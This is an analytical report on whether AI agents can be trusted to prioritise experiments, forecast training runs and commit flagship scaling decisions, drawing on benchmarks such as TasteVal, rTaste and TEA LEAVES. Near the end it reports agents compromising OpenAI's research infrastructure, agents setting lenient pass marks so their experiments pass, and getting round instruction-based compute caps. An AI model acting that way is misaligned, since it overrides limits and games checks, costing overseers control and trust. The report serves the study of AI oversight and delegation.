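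The last column sets a weak starting solution at 0 and the expert's final score at 1. Opus 5.5 improved on the starting solution by only 14% more than the expert did, so most of its advantage was speed. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The final score relative to the expert's has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

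The models' advantage is much larger on cost. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly salary. The human baseline is also demanding, because it is the best human attempt at each task, while a model's multiplier averages all of its attempts.

### Why quick feedback limits what TasteVal shows

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, and each took less than two hours of H100 time on average. Scoring a result usually took under ten minutes. A model that guessed wrong found out the same day and could try something else, which a flagship run rarely allows. TasteVal therefore rewards learning quickly from mistakes, which is valuable in a long series of ablations but not much help in a decision made once.

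The models could also track their progress with a score that came from the same kind of data as the final test. Jaffe and Sherburn removed this score in a variant of four tasks, telling the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, since the experts they were measured against had the score. Still, developers choosing data for a base model usually face this harder situation, because no such score exists for post-training headroom.

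In the transcripts, the strongest human researchers used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people typically changed one thing at a time. These habits do little harm in a small task with a reliable score, but in a scaling sweep whose curves differ by 1%, they could lead a team to add a change to the flagship recipe that only looked better because of noise.

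Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction, since a researcher who can foresee a result doesn't need to run the experiment. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these attempts, given each experiment's description and the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.61 on their scale, while randomness in training and scoring alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these errors. If the trend holds, models will close 90% of it by around October 2030, which is much slower progress than the compute multiplier suggests.

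### Choosing without seeing any results

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) removed the feedback altogether. It gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, with their code. For each paper, each model, working either alone or as a team of copies, proposed five small experiments inspired by it. The model set a threshold that each result would have to pass, gave the probability that it would pass, and ranked the five experiments from most to least worth running. Another AI agent then attempted all of them, with at most 45 minutes on one GPU to implement each. Three AI models judged the results.

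The models produced 415 experiments, and the judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those 194 also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. The models were much better at producing worthwhile experiments than at picking the best one. Their top choice matched the judges' favorite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model wrote first worked about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15).

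The models tended to write the most obvious experiment first and then rank it at the top. That experiment was also more likely to come out as predicted. A developer that let such a model decide how to use its test budget would get many confirmations of things it already suspected, which have little or no value under the value-of-information calculation.

Kanke scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used the pass rate from the other papers. A new copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals did almost as well as the one that had read the code and searched the literature. Averaging all six models' probabilities gave a better score, 0.179, so a developer can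 improve these forecasts a little by averaging several models' answers.

There were no human researchers for comparison, and AI models made every judgment of value after seeing the results. The models that ranked the five experiments also had the information that all of them would run. They might rank more carefully if their ranking decided which experiments ran.

### Reading the start of a training run

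A developer has more information once a run has started. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use that information. Its benchmark, TEA LEAVES, contains 682 real training runs collected from public records: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 that members of the public had uploaded to Hugging Face. A model sees the first 20% of a run's curve, the settings, a description and some of the code, then predicts eight later points on the curve.

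The team compared each forecast with a baseline that repeats the last value seen. A skill of 0 means the forecast is no better than the baseline, and 1 means it is perfect. At 0.66, the error is about a third of the baseline's.

| Runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
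| Public uploads | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The best language models predict smooth loss curves about as well as LC-PFN, a small network trained only to extend learning curves and given no information about the experiment beyond the curve itself. They clearly beat it on the noisy rewards of reinforcement learning, and about a third of that lead came from reading the experiment's description and code. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the best on fine-tuning, did worse on reinforcement learning than repeating the last value.

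Showing models past runs improved their forecasts more than letting them run code and search the literature. When Zhao and colleagues added the complete curves of three similar runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. Using these tools cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and raised the models' skill by at most 0.11. A developer has thousands of its own past runs, so its internal forecasts could be better than these. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on fewer than a thousand logged runs matched Claude Opus 5 at forecasting loss curves, though no model trained this way did better on reinforcement learning than simply predicting the last value.

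### Runs that are about to fail

Zhao and colleagues also mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar healthy ones. With 2% of the planned run left before the failure, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 10% left before the failure, the figure was between 61% and 67%.

A monitor used in practice needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and it will make some mistakes. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general method, a conventional statistical model, caught 41% of the failures, and the language models did no better. If 10 runs in 100 were going to fail, this monitor would catch about four of them and raise false alarms on 18 healthy ones, so fewer than one alarm in five would be right. That might be tolerable for small runs that a developer can restart without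 losing much compute. For a flagship run, such an alarm could justify a closer look but not a rollback.

The models were given only simple logged curves, while engineers have better evidence. The 801-30B team found its faults by examining the load on individual layers and text its model wrote, and Meta's engineers watched the size of the last layer's outputs. Models might do better with that information, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

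Models also have to explain the faults they spot. OpenAI tests this with OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which it built from research bottlenecks that had delayed its own projects. The test comes closer than the others to the problems a frontier developer faces, but its questions are private, so outsiders can't check the scores. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold covers much more than finding faults, so the classification is only indirect evidence about this skill.

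### Stopping the weaker runs in a sweep

Forecasts are more useful for choosing between runs than for rescuing one. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten pretraining sweeps, 85 runs in total, from two open projects, Marin and DCLM. In each replay, a developer had trained every run for 20% of its budget and could continue only some of them. When GPT-5.6 Sol picked a single run to continue, the gap between that run's final loss and the best in the sweep was on average within 1% of the sweep's range of final losses. To do as well by continuing the runs that were ahead at that point, a developer would have had to keep a quarter of the Marin runs or half of the DCLM runs. Compared with that approach, GPT-5.6 Sol's choices used 33.5% less training budget on Marin and 42.6% less on DCLM.

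For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, however, the forecasts were no better than keeping the runs that were already ahead. Ten sweeps is also a small sample, and each replay tested only one decision, while successive halving involves several.

Language models may help most when a change hasn't taken effect yet. The team trained 72 runs of a 124-million-parameter model, some with a code change that froze part of the network after the first 20% of training, so the early loss curves could not show its effect. Given a description of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 correctly predicted which would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed in this change. Picking whichever run was currently ahead was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116. Freezing part of a network early has a fairly predictable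 effect, though. When the runs differed in how long the learning rate took to come down, Opus 5 was right in 73% of 33 pairs.

The same approach works for dividing compute between projects. Zhao and colleagues gathered records of AI research agents improving their scores on a task. Given only the first 20% of one agent's attempt, no method predicted the later score better than assuming it would stay the same. Given several attempts at each task, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the tasks by how much improvement was left, with a correlation of 0.72 with the true order, compared with 0.54 for the best conventional method.

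### From one chip to a flagship run

A whole TasteVal attempt uses 40 H100-hours, about an eighth of the compute for one SmolLM3 ablation. Grok 4's training run used about 6 million times as much as the attempt. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 held for ablations, Hugging Face could have learned as much from about 50,000 GPU-hours of SmolLM3 tests as it did from 115,200, a saving equal to nearly a quarter of the main run's compute. But TasteVal allows only one experiment at a time, so each can build on the last. Developers run many tests in parallel, which gives them fewer chances to learn between rounds, and nobody has published a multiplier for parallel tests.

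The evidence is strong enough for a developer to let a good model prioritize small ablations or suggest which runs in a pretraining sweep to stop. A mistake would waste a few hundred GPU-hours, and the developer can check the model by running a few of the experiments it rejected. Relying on the same model to choose the final recipe would be much riskier. TasteVal, rTaste and the Kaggle study checked models' judgments against experiments of the same size as the ones being judged, and TEA LEAVES predicts the rest of a run that has already started. None of them tests whether a model can use small runs to predict which recipe would win at a thousand times the compute. The ranking could reverse at that scale, so even a model that read the small runs accurately could pick the wrong recipe.

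## Testing AI judgment on past scaling decisions

To test an AI's judgment directly, a lab would have the model use small runs to choose between two flagship recipes, then train both at full size. Testing 20 such choices would take 40 flagship runs. At the cost Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, those runs would total almost $20 billion, and they would keep one cluster busy for about 11 years.

### Why evaluations avoid large commitments

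Examiners could test a model on the scaling decisions that developers make anyway, but such decisions are rare. Each outcome also takes months to learn, and by then newer models may have replaced the one under test.

Companies also keep their records private, so outsiders can't see what a team knew when it launched. Even the company has no result for the recipe it rejected. As *DataDecide* points out, researchers had usually defended a selection method by training one impressive large model on the recipe it chose, or by accurately forecasting the scores of a few large models. Neither kind of evidence shows that the rejected recipes would have done worse.

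Benchmark designers need tasks that many models can attempt several times and that give a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn accepted a task for TasteVal only if a human expert could far exceed a simple baseline within the 40-hour limit on one chip. Zhao and colleagues note that every benchmark of this kind requires agents to decide which experiments to continue but scores only the finished result. A model that wasted most of its budget and got lucky at the end can therefore score as well as one that used it well.

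### What one attempt costs

The benchmarks in the table cover different tasks. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering tasks. MLE-bench uses past Kaggle competitions, and PostTrainBench asks an agent to fine-tune a small base model. AlphaLab is a research system whose agents plan, write and run their own experiments. In *AlphaLab*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had it look for the best language model with fewer than 100 million parameters that it could train in 20 minutes.

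| Benchmark or run | Limit | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaLab, one experiment | 20 minutes on one H100 | 0.33 |
| PostTrainBench, one attempt | 10 hours on one H100 | 10 |
| AlphaLab, whole search | 50 experiments | about 17 |
| MLE-bench, one attempt | 24 hours on one A10, a weaker chip | 24 |
| TasteVal, one attempt | 40 H100-hours | 40 |
| RE-Bench, one attempt | 8 hours on up to six H100s | up to 48 |
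| SmolLM3 main run | | 276,480 |
| Grok 4 | | about 246 million |

Jaffe and Sherburn's evaluation of 20 models, with six attempts at each of eight tasks, would have used at most 38,400 H100-hours. That is about a seventh of the compute used in the main training run for SmolLM3, a small model.

Small experiments differ from flagship runs in number as well as size. An AlphaLab agent that wastes one experiment has 49 left, while a developer that wastes its flagship run can't try again. A small benchmark could still test this kind of decision by allowing only one attempt. One RE-Bench task comes close, since participants have to choose settings for a training run larger than any they are allowed to carry out.

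### Building a test from a past decision

A past decision already has an outcome, so an examiner can ask a model to make the decision again without paying for the run. In this kind of test, a retrospective prediction task, the examiner knows the outcome and hides it from the model. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run from 2025 shows how it could work:

1. Choose a decision and fix its date. Marin launched without QK normalization, the step inside the attention layers that it later added to stop the loss from spiking. The decision is whether to include that step at launch.
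2. Freeze a dossier on that date. It should contain everything the team had and nothing later, including the recipe, earlier loss curves, prices and deadlines. Marin had trained an 8-billion-parameter model with few spikes. According to Marin's notes on the repair, trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters were also smooth, and their evaluation losses were ahead of schedule.
3. Ask for a choice, with probabilities. The model might estimate the chance that instability will force a change of recipe, and how much each option would affect the final loss.
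4. Offer a budget for further tests. The model can request more results, and the examiner supplies them from runs that somebody has already completed, charging what they originally cost.
5. Reveal the outcome and score the answers.

Marin's retrospective reports that training went as expected for about 70,000 steps, although with many more loss spikes than the 8-billion-parameter model had. The team knew QK normalization was a good idea but thought they could train without it. An AI model that relied on the smooth trials would probably have made the same mistake.

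Nobody trained the 32-billion-parameter model with QK normalization from the start, so the examiner can check a forecast of instability but can't calculate how much the team lost by leaving the normalization out.

### Scoring the choices

Scoring agents by their share of correct choices can rank them in the wrong order, because it ignores how much each mistake raises the loss. Suppose two agents each make ten decisions. Agent A picks the worse recipe twice, and each mistake raises the final loss by 0.10. Agent B picks the worse recipe four times, but each mistake raises the loss by only 0.01. A is right 80% of the time and B only 60%. However, A's mean regret, the average increase in loss per decision, is 2 × 0.10 / 10 = 0.02, while B's is 4 × 0.01 / 10 = 0.004, so B is the better decision-maker.

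The gap between A and B is wider when measured in money. In Kimi Linear's scaling sweep, the standard design's loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.0536. If a flagship model with a loss of 2.0 followed that formula, a team would need about 10% more compute to make up for a loss 0.01 higher, and about 150% more for a loss 0.10 higher. On a $500 million run, A's mistakes would cost an average of about $150 million per decision and B's about $20 million. Any spending on tests should count against B, but even at $20 million per decision, B would still be far ahead.

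Zhao and colleagues measured regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst runs in a sweep. This lets an examiner average regret across sweeps whose losses are on different scales. But choosing the worst of several nearly identical recipes then counts as a total failure, so even a rough estimate of regret in compute or dollars is better for a flagship decision.

Regret also doesn't reflect how confident the agent was. If two agents recommend a launch that fails, one after giving it a 95% chance of success and the other 55%, their regret is identical, but their Brier scores are 0.90 and 0.30. The first agent is the more dangerous adviser, so an examiner should report both measures.

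Forecast accuracy is also a weak guide to how well a model chooses runs. In the TEA LEAVES replays, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.23 between how well a model forecast training curves and how much training budget its choices saved. Part of the reason is that an error shared by every run in a sweep, like those in the OLMo 2 forecasts, doesn't change how the runs rank.

The examiner should also score two simple rules on the same cases, such as always keeping the old recipe and always picking the option that led in the largest test, because an agent that can't beat them adds nothing to the decision.

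### Where the answers could come from

*DataDecide* is the cleanest public source of answers because it includes target-size runs for all 25 data recipes, so an examiner can calculate the regret of any choice. Its smaller runs, at 13 other sizes, could supply the results that an agent requests with its test budget. There are 53,130 ways to pick five recipes from 25, so an examiner could generate many questions, but they would all depend on the same 25 recipes and cover only data choices. Each target run also used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 170,000 times less than a recent frontier run.

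Marin's public logs cover more kinds of decision. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links many experiments to a discussion page, the training curves and a short conclusion. For example, the conclusion about a penalty on large output values was "seems not harmful. We'll use it." But a conclusion like this is the team's reading of an experiment and may not describe what happened in the big run. Scoring a model's answers against it would measure whether the model agrees with Marin.

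The decisions can also be hard to date. Marin explains in its retrospective that it did not plan the later training phases of its 8-billion-parameter model in advance, and that the team reacted to changing timelines and new data. Marin's *Pre-training under infinite compute* contains logs from about 2,000 runs, but the researchers had already built much of their intuition in much smaller runs. A dossier made from the logs alone would probably leave out part of what they knew.

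Developers' private records would be the best source, because no public dataset can match a large company's dated internal documents, hundreds of small experiments a year, and handful of flagship outcomes. The company could also train some of the options it rejected to see how they would have performed. Doing this for 20 past decisions at SmolLM3's scale would take about 5.5 million GPU-hours, or $11 million at $2 an hour. That is about 2% of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. However, a flagship run would still use nearly a thousand times as much compute as each of these runs, and outsiders would have to trust the company's account of the results.

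### Threats and remedies

A model's training data may include the outcomes of the decisions it is tested on. Zhao and colleagues measured how much this kind of leak can affect scores. NCPL, a predictor trained on past runs, had a skill of 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep as the test run, and 0.28 when it did not. They therefore kept runs that shared part of their training history on the same side of the split between training and test data. Before evaluating any model, they computed a fingerprint of the main test sets so that anyone could detect a later edit.

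The best protection against a model remembering outcomes is to test it on decisions whose outcomes came after its training data ends. Zhao and colleagues tested their small trained model on 129 runs created after they had trained it, and its skill was 0.72, so it had learned more than the outcomes of earlier runs. For older cases, an examiner can remove names and ask the model to guess the outcome without the dossier. If it does better than chance, the case is not a fair test. Removing every identifying detail from public runs changed the models' forecasting error by at most 4%, which suggests that they weren't relying on recognizing those runs. The risk is higher for famous decisions, and hiding the name of a well-known dataset may also hide how its makers filtered it, which is evidence the model should have.

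Selection bias is harder to fix because developers learn full-scale outcomes only for the changes they launch. Suppose a developer considers 40 changes and launches ten, of which eight work. Of the 30 it rejected, five would also have worked. An agent that approves everything would be right on 80% of the launched changes but only about a third of all 40. The developer can correct for this by training a random sample of rejected changes at moderate size and including them in the test. The test should also include abandoned runs. Zhao and colleagues point out that failures and RL rewards, which models forecast worst, are also the outcomes researchers write up least often.

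Hindsight can get into the dossier through its wording. Marin's 32-billion-parameter retrospective discusses the loss spikes at length because it was written after they had become a serious problem, so a summary of it would draw attention to the right warning sign. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains the design of Marin's largest model, but it was published four days after pretraining ended. Messages, code changes and plots from before the decision are safer, though messier. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should select them, so that warnings that came to nothing are kept too. To check for clues left in the wording, the examiner can then delete the experimental results and see whether a model can still guess the outcome.

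With few cases, luck can easily decide how agents rank. An agent that gets eight of ten decisions right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%. Reliably distinguishing an agent that is 80% accurate from one that is 60% accurate takes about 80 independent decisions per agent, or somewhat fewer if both judge the same cases. Ranking agents by mean regret may take more, because one disastrous choice can outweigh all the others. Comparisons between neighboring sizes on the developer's ladder would add cases, but the test should count closely related decisions as one.

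Noise in the outcomes can make an agent appear to have regret when it has none. Suppose all 25 recipes in a test were equally good, but each score had a standard deviation of two points, the upper end of what *DataDecide* found for single benchmarks. Averaging three seeds reduces this to about 1.2 points, yet the luckiest recipe would still appear about 2.3 points better than average, so an agent that chose at random would seem to have lost about 2.3 points. The examiner can avoid this by using one seed to identify the best recipe and the other two to measure the gap.

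The agents' results also vary between runs. Hogan and colleagues ran AlphaLab's search five times with the same model and inputs, and the best loss from each run ranged from 0.964 to 1.020 bits per byte of text. The worst run only matched a much simpler method that tries one change at a time. An examiner should therefore give each dossier to an agent several times and average the scores.

### Forecasts registered before launch

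Most of these problems disappear if the forecaster publishes a prediction before the run starts. The outcome can't be in the model's training data, and nobody can rewrite the dossier to fit it or quietly drop a case that went badly. Marin seems to be the only project that regularly does this for large training runs, although its forecasts come from scaling laws, not AI agents.

Its first large test was Delphi, a series of models trained on one recipe at different scales. The team predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model by extrapolating from models trained with at least 300 times less compute. The prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The team forecast benchmark scores in two steps, much as the OLMo 2 team had.

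In spring 2026, Marin launched a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the run finished within 1% of that. An error of 1%, or about 0.023, is very good for planning but may be too large for choosing between two recipes with similar losses.

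Marin then scaled up to 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and posted the predicted loss on the run's public page. Open Athena, the organization behind Marin, also predicted the finished model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). It announced this prediction about two weeks into the run, when most of the training was still ahead. Hall wrote at the time that the run was matching the team's predictions and going "almost boringly well". Pretraining finished on November 5, before the December 1 date Open Athena had expected.

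The run's loss curve also shows why a registered forecast needs conditions. During training, Marin changed the data mixture and twice lengthened its training passages, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Either change can move the training loss without making the model better or worse. A forecast should therefore list the changes it assumes and name a test that stays the same throughout, such as a benchmark.

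Marin's forecasts concern only the recipe it chose, so they can be accurate even if a rejected recipe would have been better. An open project could also test forecasts of which recipe is better. Before each new step on its ladder, it could ask several AI agents which of two recipes will win at the next size, record their probabilities alongside the team's, and train both. The ladder would already include most of these runs, so the test would add little compute. The agents could also make forecasts about the flagship run, for example whether it will need a rollback or finish by its planned date. Those results would take months to arrive, and the outcomes of several questions about one run would be strongly correlated.

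## How reliable an agent must be before it commits a large run

Even if an AI agent has done well on a developer's past decisions and on forecasts registered in advance, the developer still has to decide whether to let it launch a flagship run without a person's approval. The threshold for adopting an untested change, L/(G + L), also applies here, with G as the gain from a right decision and L as the loss from a wrong one. If the loss is nine times the gain, the developer should act on the agent's approval only if that approval is at least 90% likely to be right.

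### Approvals and stated confidence

The 90% bar applies to the changes the agent approves, and the agent's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it meets that bar. Suppose an agent judges 90% of good changes and 90% of harmful ones correctly. If 70% of the candidates are good, about 95% of the changes it approves will work. If only 30% are good, the figure drops to 79%, below the bar. To reach 90% with this weaker mix, the agent could approve no more than about 4% of the harmful changes. A developer therefore has to test an agent on a mix of good and bad candidates like the one it will face.

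An agent can also give a probability for each change, and the developer can compare it with the threshold. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that changes rated at 95% work about 95% of the time. Suppose G is $10 million and L is $90 million. If a 95% rating is accurate, adopting the change gains $5 million on average. If changes with that rating really work 80% of the time, adopting one loses $10 million on average. A developer can correct for this overconfidence by treating "95%" as 80%, but it needs a long record of forecasts to learn the correction.

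There is some evidence that agents need correcting. Kanke cites two studies in which agents were overconfident about their success on coding tasks, even though the tasks had clear criteria. Kanke also cites Ho and colleagues, who found language models strongly biased toward approving research proposals, and Kirgis and colleagues, who found research agents weak at judging when they had enough evidence. An agent with all these faults would launch a large run too early.

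### Comparing agents with the people who decide now

People make mistakes too, as Marin's team did when it launched its 32-billion-parameter model without QK normalization. Developers should therefore compare an agent with their own researchers, taking into account the time and salaries spent on the researchers' decisions.

Suppose 70% of candidates are good, with the same G and L as before. A committee of researchers that approves 90% of the good changes and 10% of the harmful ones gains an average of $3.6 million per candidate. An agent that approves 85% of the good ones and 12% of the harmful ones gains $2.7 million. The agent is still the better choice if the committee costs over $0.9 million more per candidate in salaries and delay. More than 90% of the changes each approves would work, so the bar alone doesn't determine which of them should decide.

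A developer can compare the two judges with fewer tests by giving them the same candidates and testing only those on which they disagree. If they agree on 90 of 100 changes, only the other ten help determine which judge is better. Ten is a small sample, though, and if the judges were equally good, the agent would still be right on at least eight of the ten about 5% of the time.

### How many decisions it takes to show reliability

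An agent with a 5% error rate has a 0.95^n chance of making n independent decisions without an error. This chance falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 decisions without an error are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The table gives the number of error-free decisions needed for three sizes of loss, counting only decisions in which the agent approved a change.

| Loss compared with gain | Error rate to rule out | Approvals needed with no errors | Approvals needed with one error | Time to get the error-free record at four flagship decisions a year |
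|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | 29 | 46 | about 7 years |
| 19 times | 5% | 59 | 93 | about 15 years |
| 99 times | 1% | 299 | 473 | about 75 years |

As a rule of thumb, if the possible loss from a change is k times the gain, the agent needs a record of about 3(k + 1) approvals without an error. A change that would save 5% of a run but could ruin all of it has a loss 20 times the gain, so the agent needs about 60 approvals. No agent can build that record on flagship runs, because the developer would replace it with a newer model long before then.

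The test also rejects many good agents. One with a true error rate of 1% would make at least one mistake in 59 decisions about 45% of the time.

A developer that wants the best average result needs less evidence than one that requires 95% confidence. Suppose it starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n correct decisions in a row, the chance that the next one is right is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight decisions and 95% after 18. The 90% threshold already accounts for the size of the loss, so this developer could delegate after eight correct approvals instead of 29. But with so few cases, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption, and a developer that began by expecting most agents to be poor judges would need many more correct approvals.

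People can't pass the 59-decision test either, because nobody has made that many decisions about flagship runs. Most of the evidence about how reliable people and agents are has to come from smaller runs.

### Whether small decisions are evidence about large ones

An agent that works on hundreds of small experiments can build a long record in months, but decisions within one project share code, data and a baseline, so a single hidden fault can make many of them wrong together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With a correlation of 0.2, 300 decisions in ten groups of 30 count as about 44 independent ones. If all 300 were right, that would rule out a 10% error rate but not a 5% one.

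In a small ablation, the agent judges a change at a size the developer can test the same week, but a flagship run also requires it to predict how changes will perform at a size nobody has tested, where their ranking may reverse. A developer can measure how much harder this is by asking the agent, at each rung of the de-risking ladder, which changes will still help one and two rungs higher.

Grok 4's training run used about 800,000 times the compute of one SmolLM3 ablation, or nearly six tenfold steps. If an agent were right 97% of the time at the ablation's size and lost two percentage points with each tenfold step, it would be right only about 85% of the time at Grok 4's size. It would then miss a 90% bar that it had cleared easily at the smaller size. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this decline for agents or for people.

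Poor results on small decisions are more informative than good ones. If an agent mistakes noise for improvement in a 300-GPU-hour test, a developer has no obvious reason to expect it to do better with a flagship run, and can rule it out.

### Levels of delegation

An agent can be much less reliable when a later test can catch its mistakes. Suppose testing a change at the next rung costs $1 million, and a change that works is worth $25 million in the flagship run. If the test is accurate, the developer should run it whenever the change has more than a 4% chance of working. An agent could make this decision well even if it is far too unreliable to launch the flagship run.

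| What the agent decides | What a mistake costs | Evidence the developer should have |
|---|---|---|
| Which experiments to propose | Researchers' time spent on poor ideas | Its ideas lead to adopted changes about as often as researchers' ideas do |
| Which tests to run under a compute cap | At most the cap | Its code passes tests with known answers, and it can't raise the cap |
| Which changes to promote to the next rung | The cost of the next test, or a lost improvement | The changes it promotes hold up as often as those people promote, and a sample of its rejections does worse |
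| Which candidate runs to stop | A good candidate, usually without anyone noticing | Low regret, measured by finishing a random sample of the stopped runs |
| Whether to commit the flagship run | Up to the whole run | Dozens of correct decisions close to full size |

A cap protects the developer only if the agent can't get around it, so a limit written into the agent's instructions is much weaker than one the cluster enforces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on July 20 the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training jobs, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

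People should set the pass mark when an agent promotes changes, because an agent that sets its own can promote a weak change by setting the mark low. In Kanke's study, four agents tested the same idea. Three set the pass mark at a difference of 5 percentage points, and their experiments passed. The fourth set it at 8 points, and its experiment failed, even though all three AI reviewers read all four results as supporting the idea.

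A developer can estimate how many good candidates an agent is losing by finishing a random sample of the runs it stops, which takes relatively little compute. If the agent stops 80 of 100 runs after a fifth of their training, the developer saves 64% of the compute needed to finish them all. Finishing a random eight of the stopped runs reduces the saving to about 58%.

A developer could also let an agent pause the flagship run but not launch it. On a $500 million run lasting 100 days, a one-day pause costs about $5 million. If a fault would waste $50 million without the pause, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 10%. If 10% of runs were going to fail, nearly one in five alarms from the best general method in the TEA LEAVES tests would be right. That might justify a short pause, though a developer can often investigate while the run continues.

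### What developers delegate now

In 2026, METR assessed the risks of agents inside four frontier labs. According to Kanke, it found no signs that any of the four left its research direction or budgets to agents. The two companies that have since published figures on agents' work both say people are still in charge.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

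OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into six kinds of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. The small share is weak evidence about who decides, because an agent could recommend launching a $500 million run in one sentence, far less text than a program takes. OpenAI's statement that people make these decisions is better evidence, although outsiders can't check it.

Anthropic announced in September that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. The figure is based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, so somebody has already chosen the task. At the top level, the AI would also identify the problem, decide what work to do and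 deploy the solution without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic found no area of its research at that level. The 26% therefore doesn't measure how often Claude decides what to scale.

People can keep the formal authority to launch a run and still depend on agents for the evidence. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so its researchers can't have read everything their agents did. At Anthropic, automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and about 50 of those reached a person. That monitoring looks for dangerous behavior, so a badly designed ablation would probably never trigger it. An executive who approves a launch after reading an agent's summary of 200 experiments has delegated part of the decision.

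Staff surveys are also a poor way to decide how much to delegate. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey of how staff used the model gave little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and framing of the questions, and said that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

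### Whether to let agents launch flagship runs

The best argument for delegating to agents comes from small tasks. In TasteVal, the strongest model used less than half the compute of the best human expert to reach the same score, and an attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A developer that replaced a thousand expert attempts a year would save almost $9 million and get results sooner. Agents' other skills have also improved quickly. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic) reports that AI systems could reproduce research results about 20% of the time on a benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it 15 months later.

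The saving matters much less for a flagship run. Using a model instead of an expert saves $8,800 per attempt, which is less than 0.002% of $500 million, and a developer makes this decision only a few times a year. The developer gets most of the benefit by letting agents do the experiments beforehand. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, while Anthropic described Claude as working under human supervision.

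Delay is a better reason to delegate a launch to an agent. Amodei wrote that holding back Anthropic's models had led to "costly delays" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But while people decide whether to launch, the chips can do other work. When OpenAI tightened restrictions on the Astra model in August, the number of chips assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. A developer can also start its review before the cluster is ready. If the review ran late, the developer would still lose time against competitors, which matters more when several companies are only months apart.

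One argument against letting an agent launch a large run is that nobody can repeat the launch. Another is that the agent's probabilities cover only the failures it has considered, and some faults appear only after the pilots have ended, as most of the load imbalance in the 801-30B run did. People have the same weakness, and nobody has shown whether people or agents are better at allowing for unknown faults.

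Agents may also share blind spots. On one of Kanke's papers, four models from at least two companies all wrote the same experiment first, whether each worked alone or as a team. Asking several agents to approve a launch may therefore protect less than asking several people who have worked on different projects, although people in one company can think alike too.

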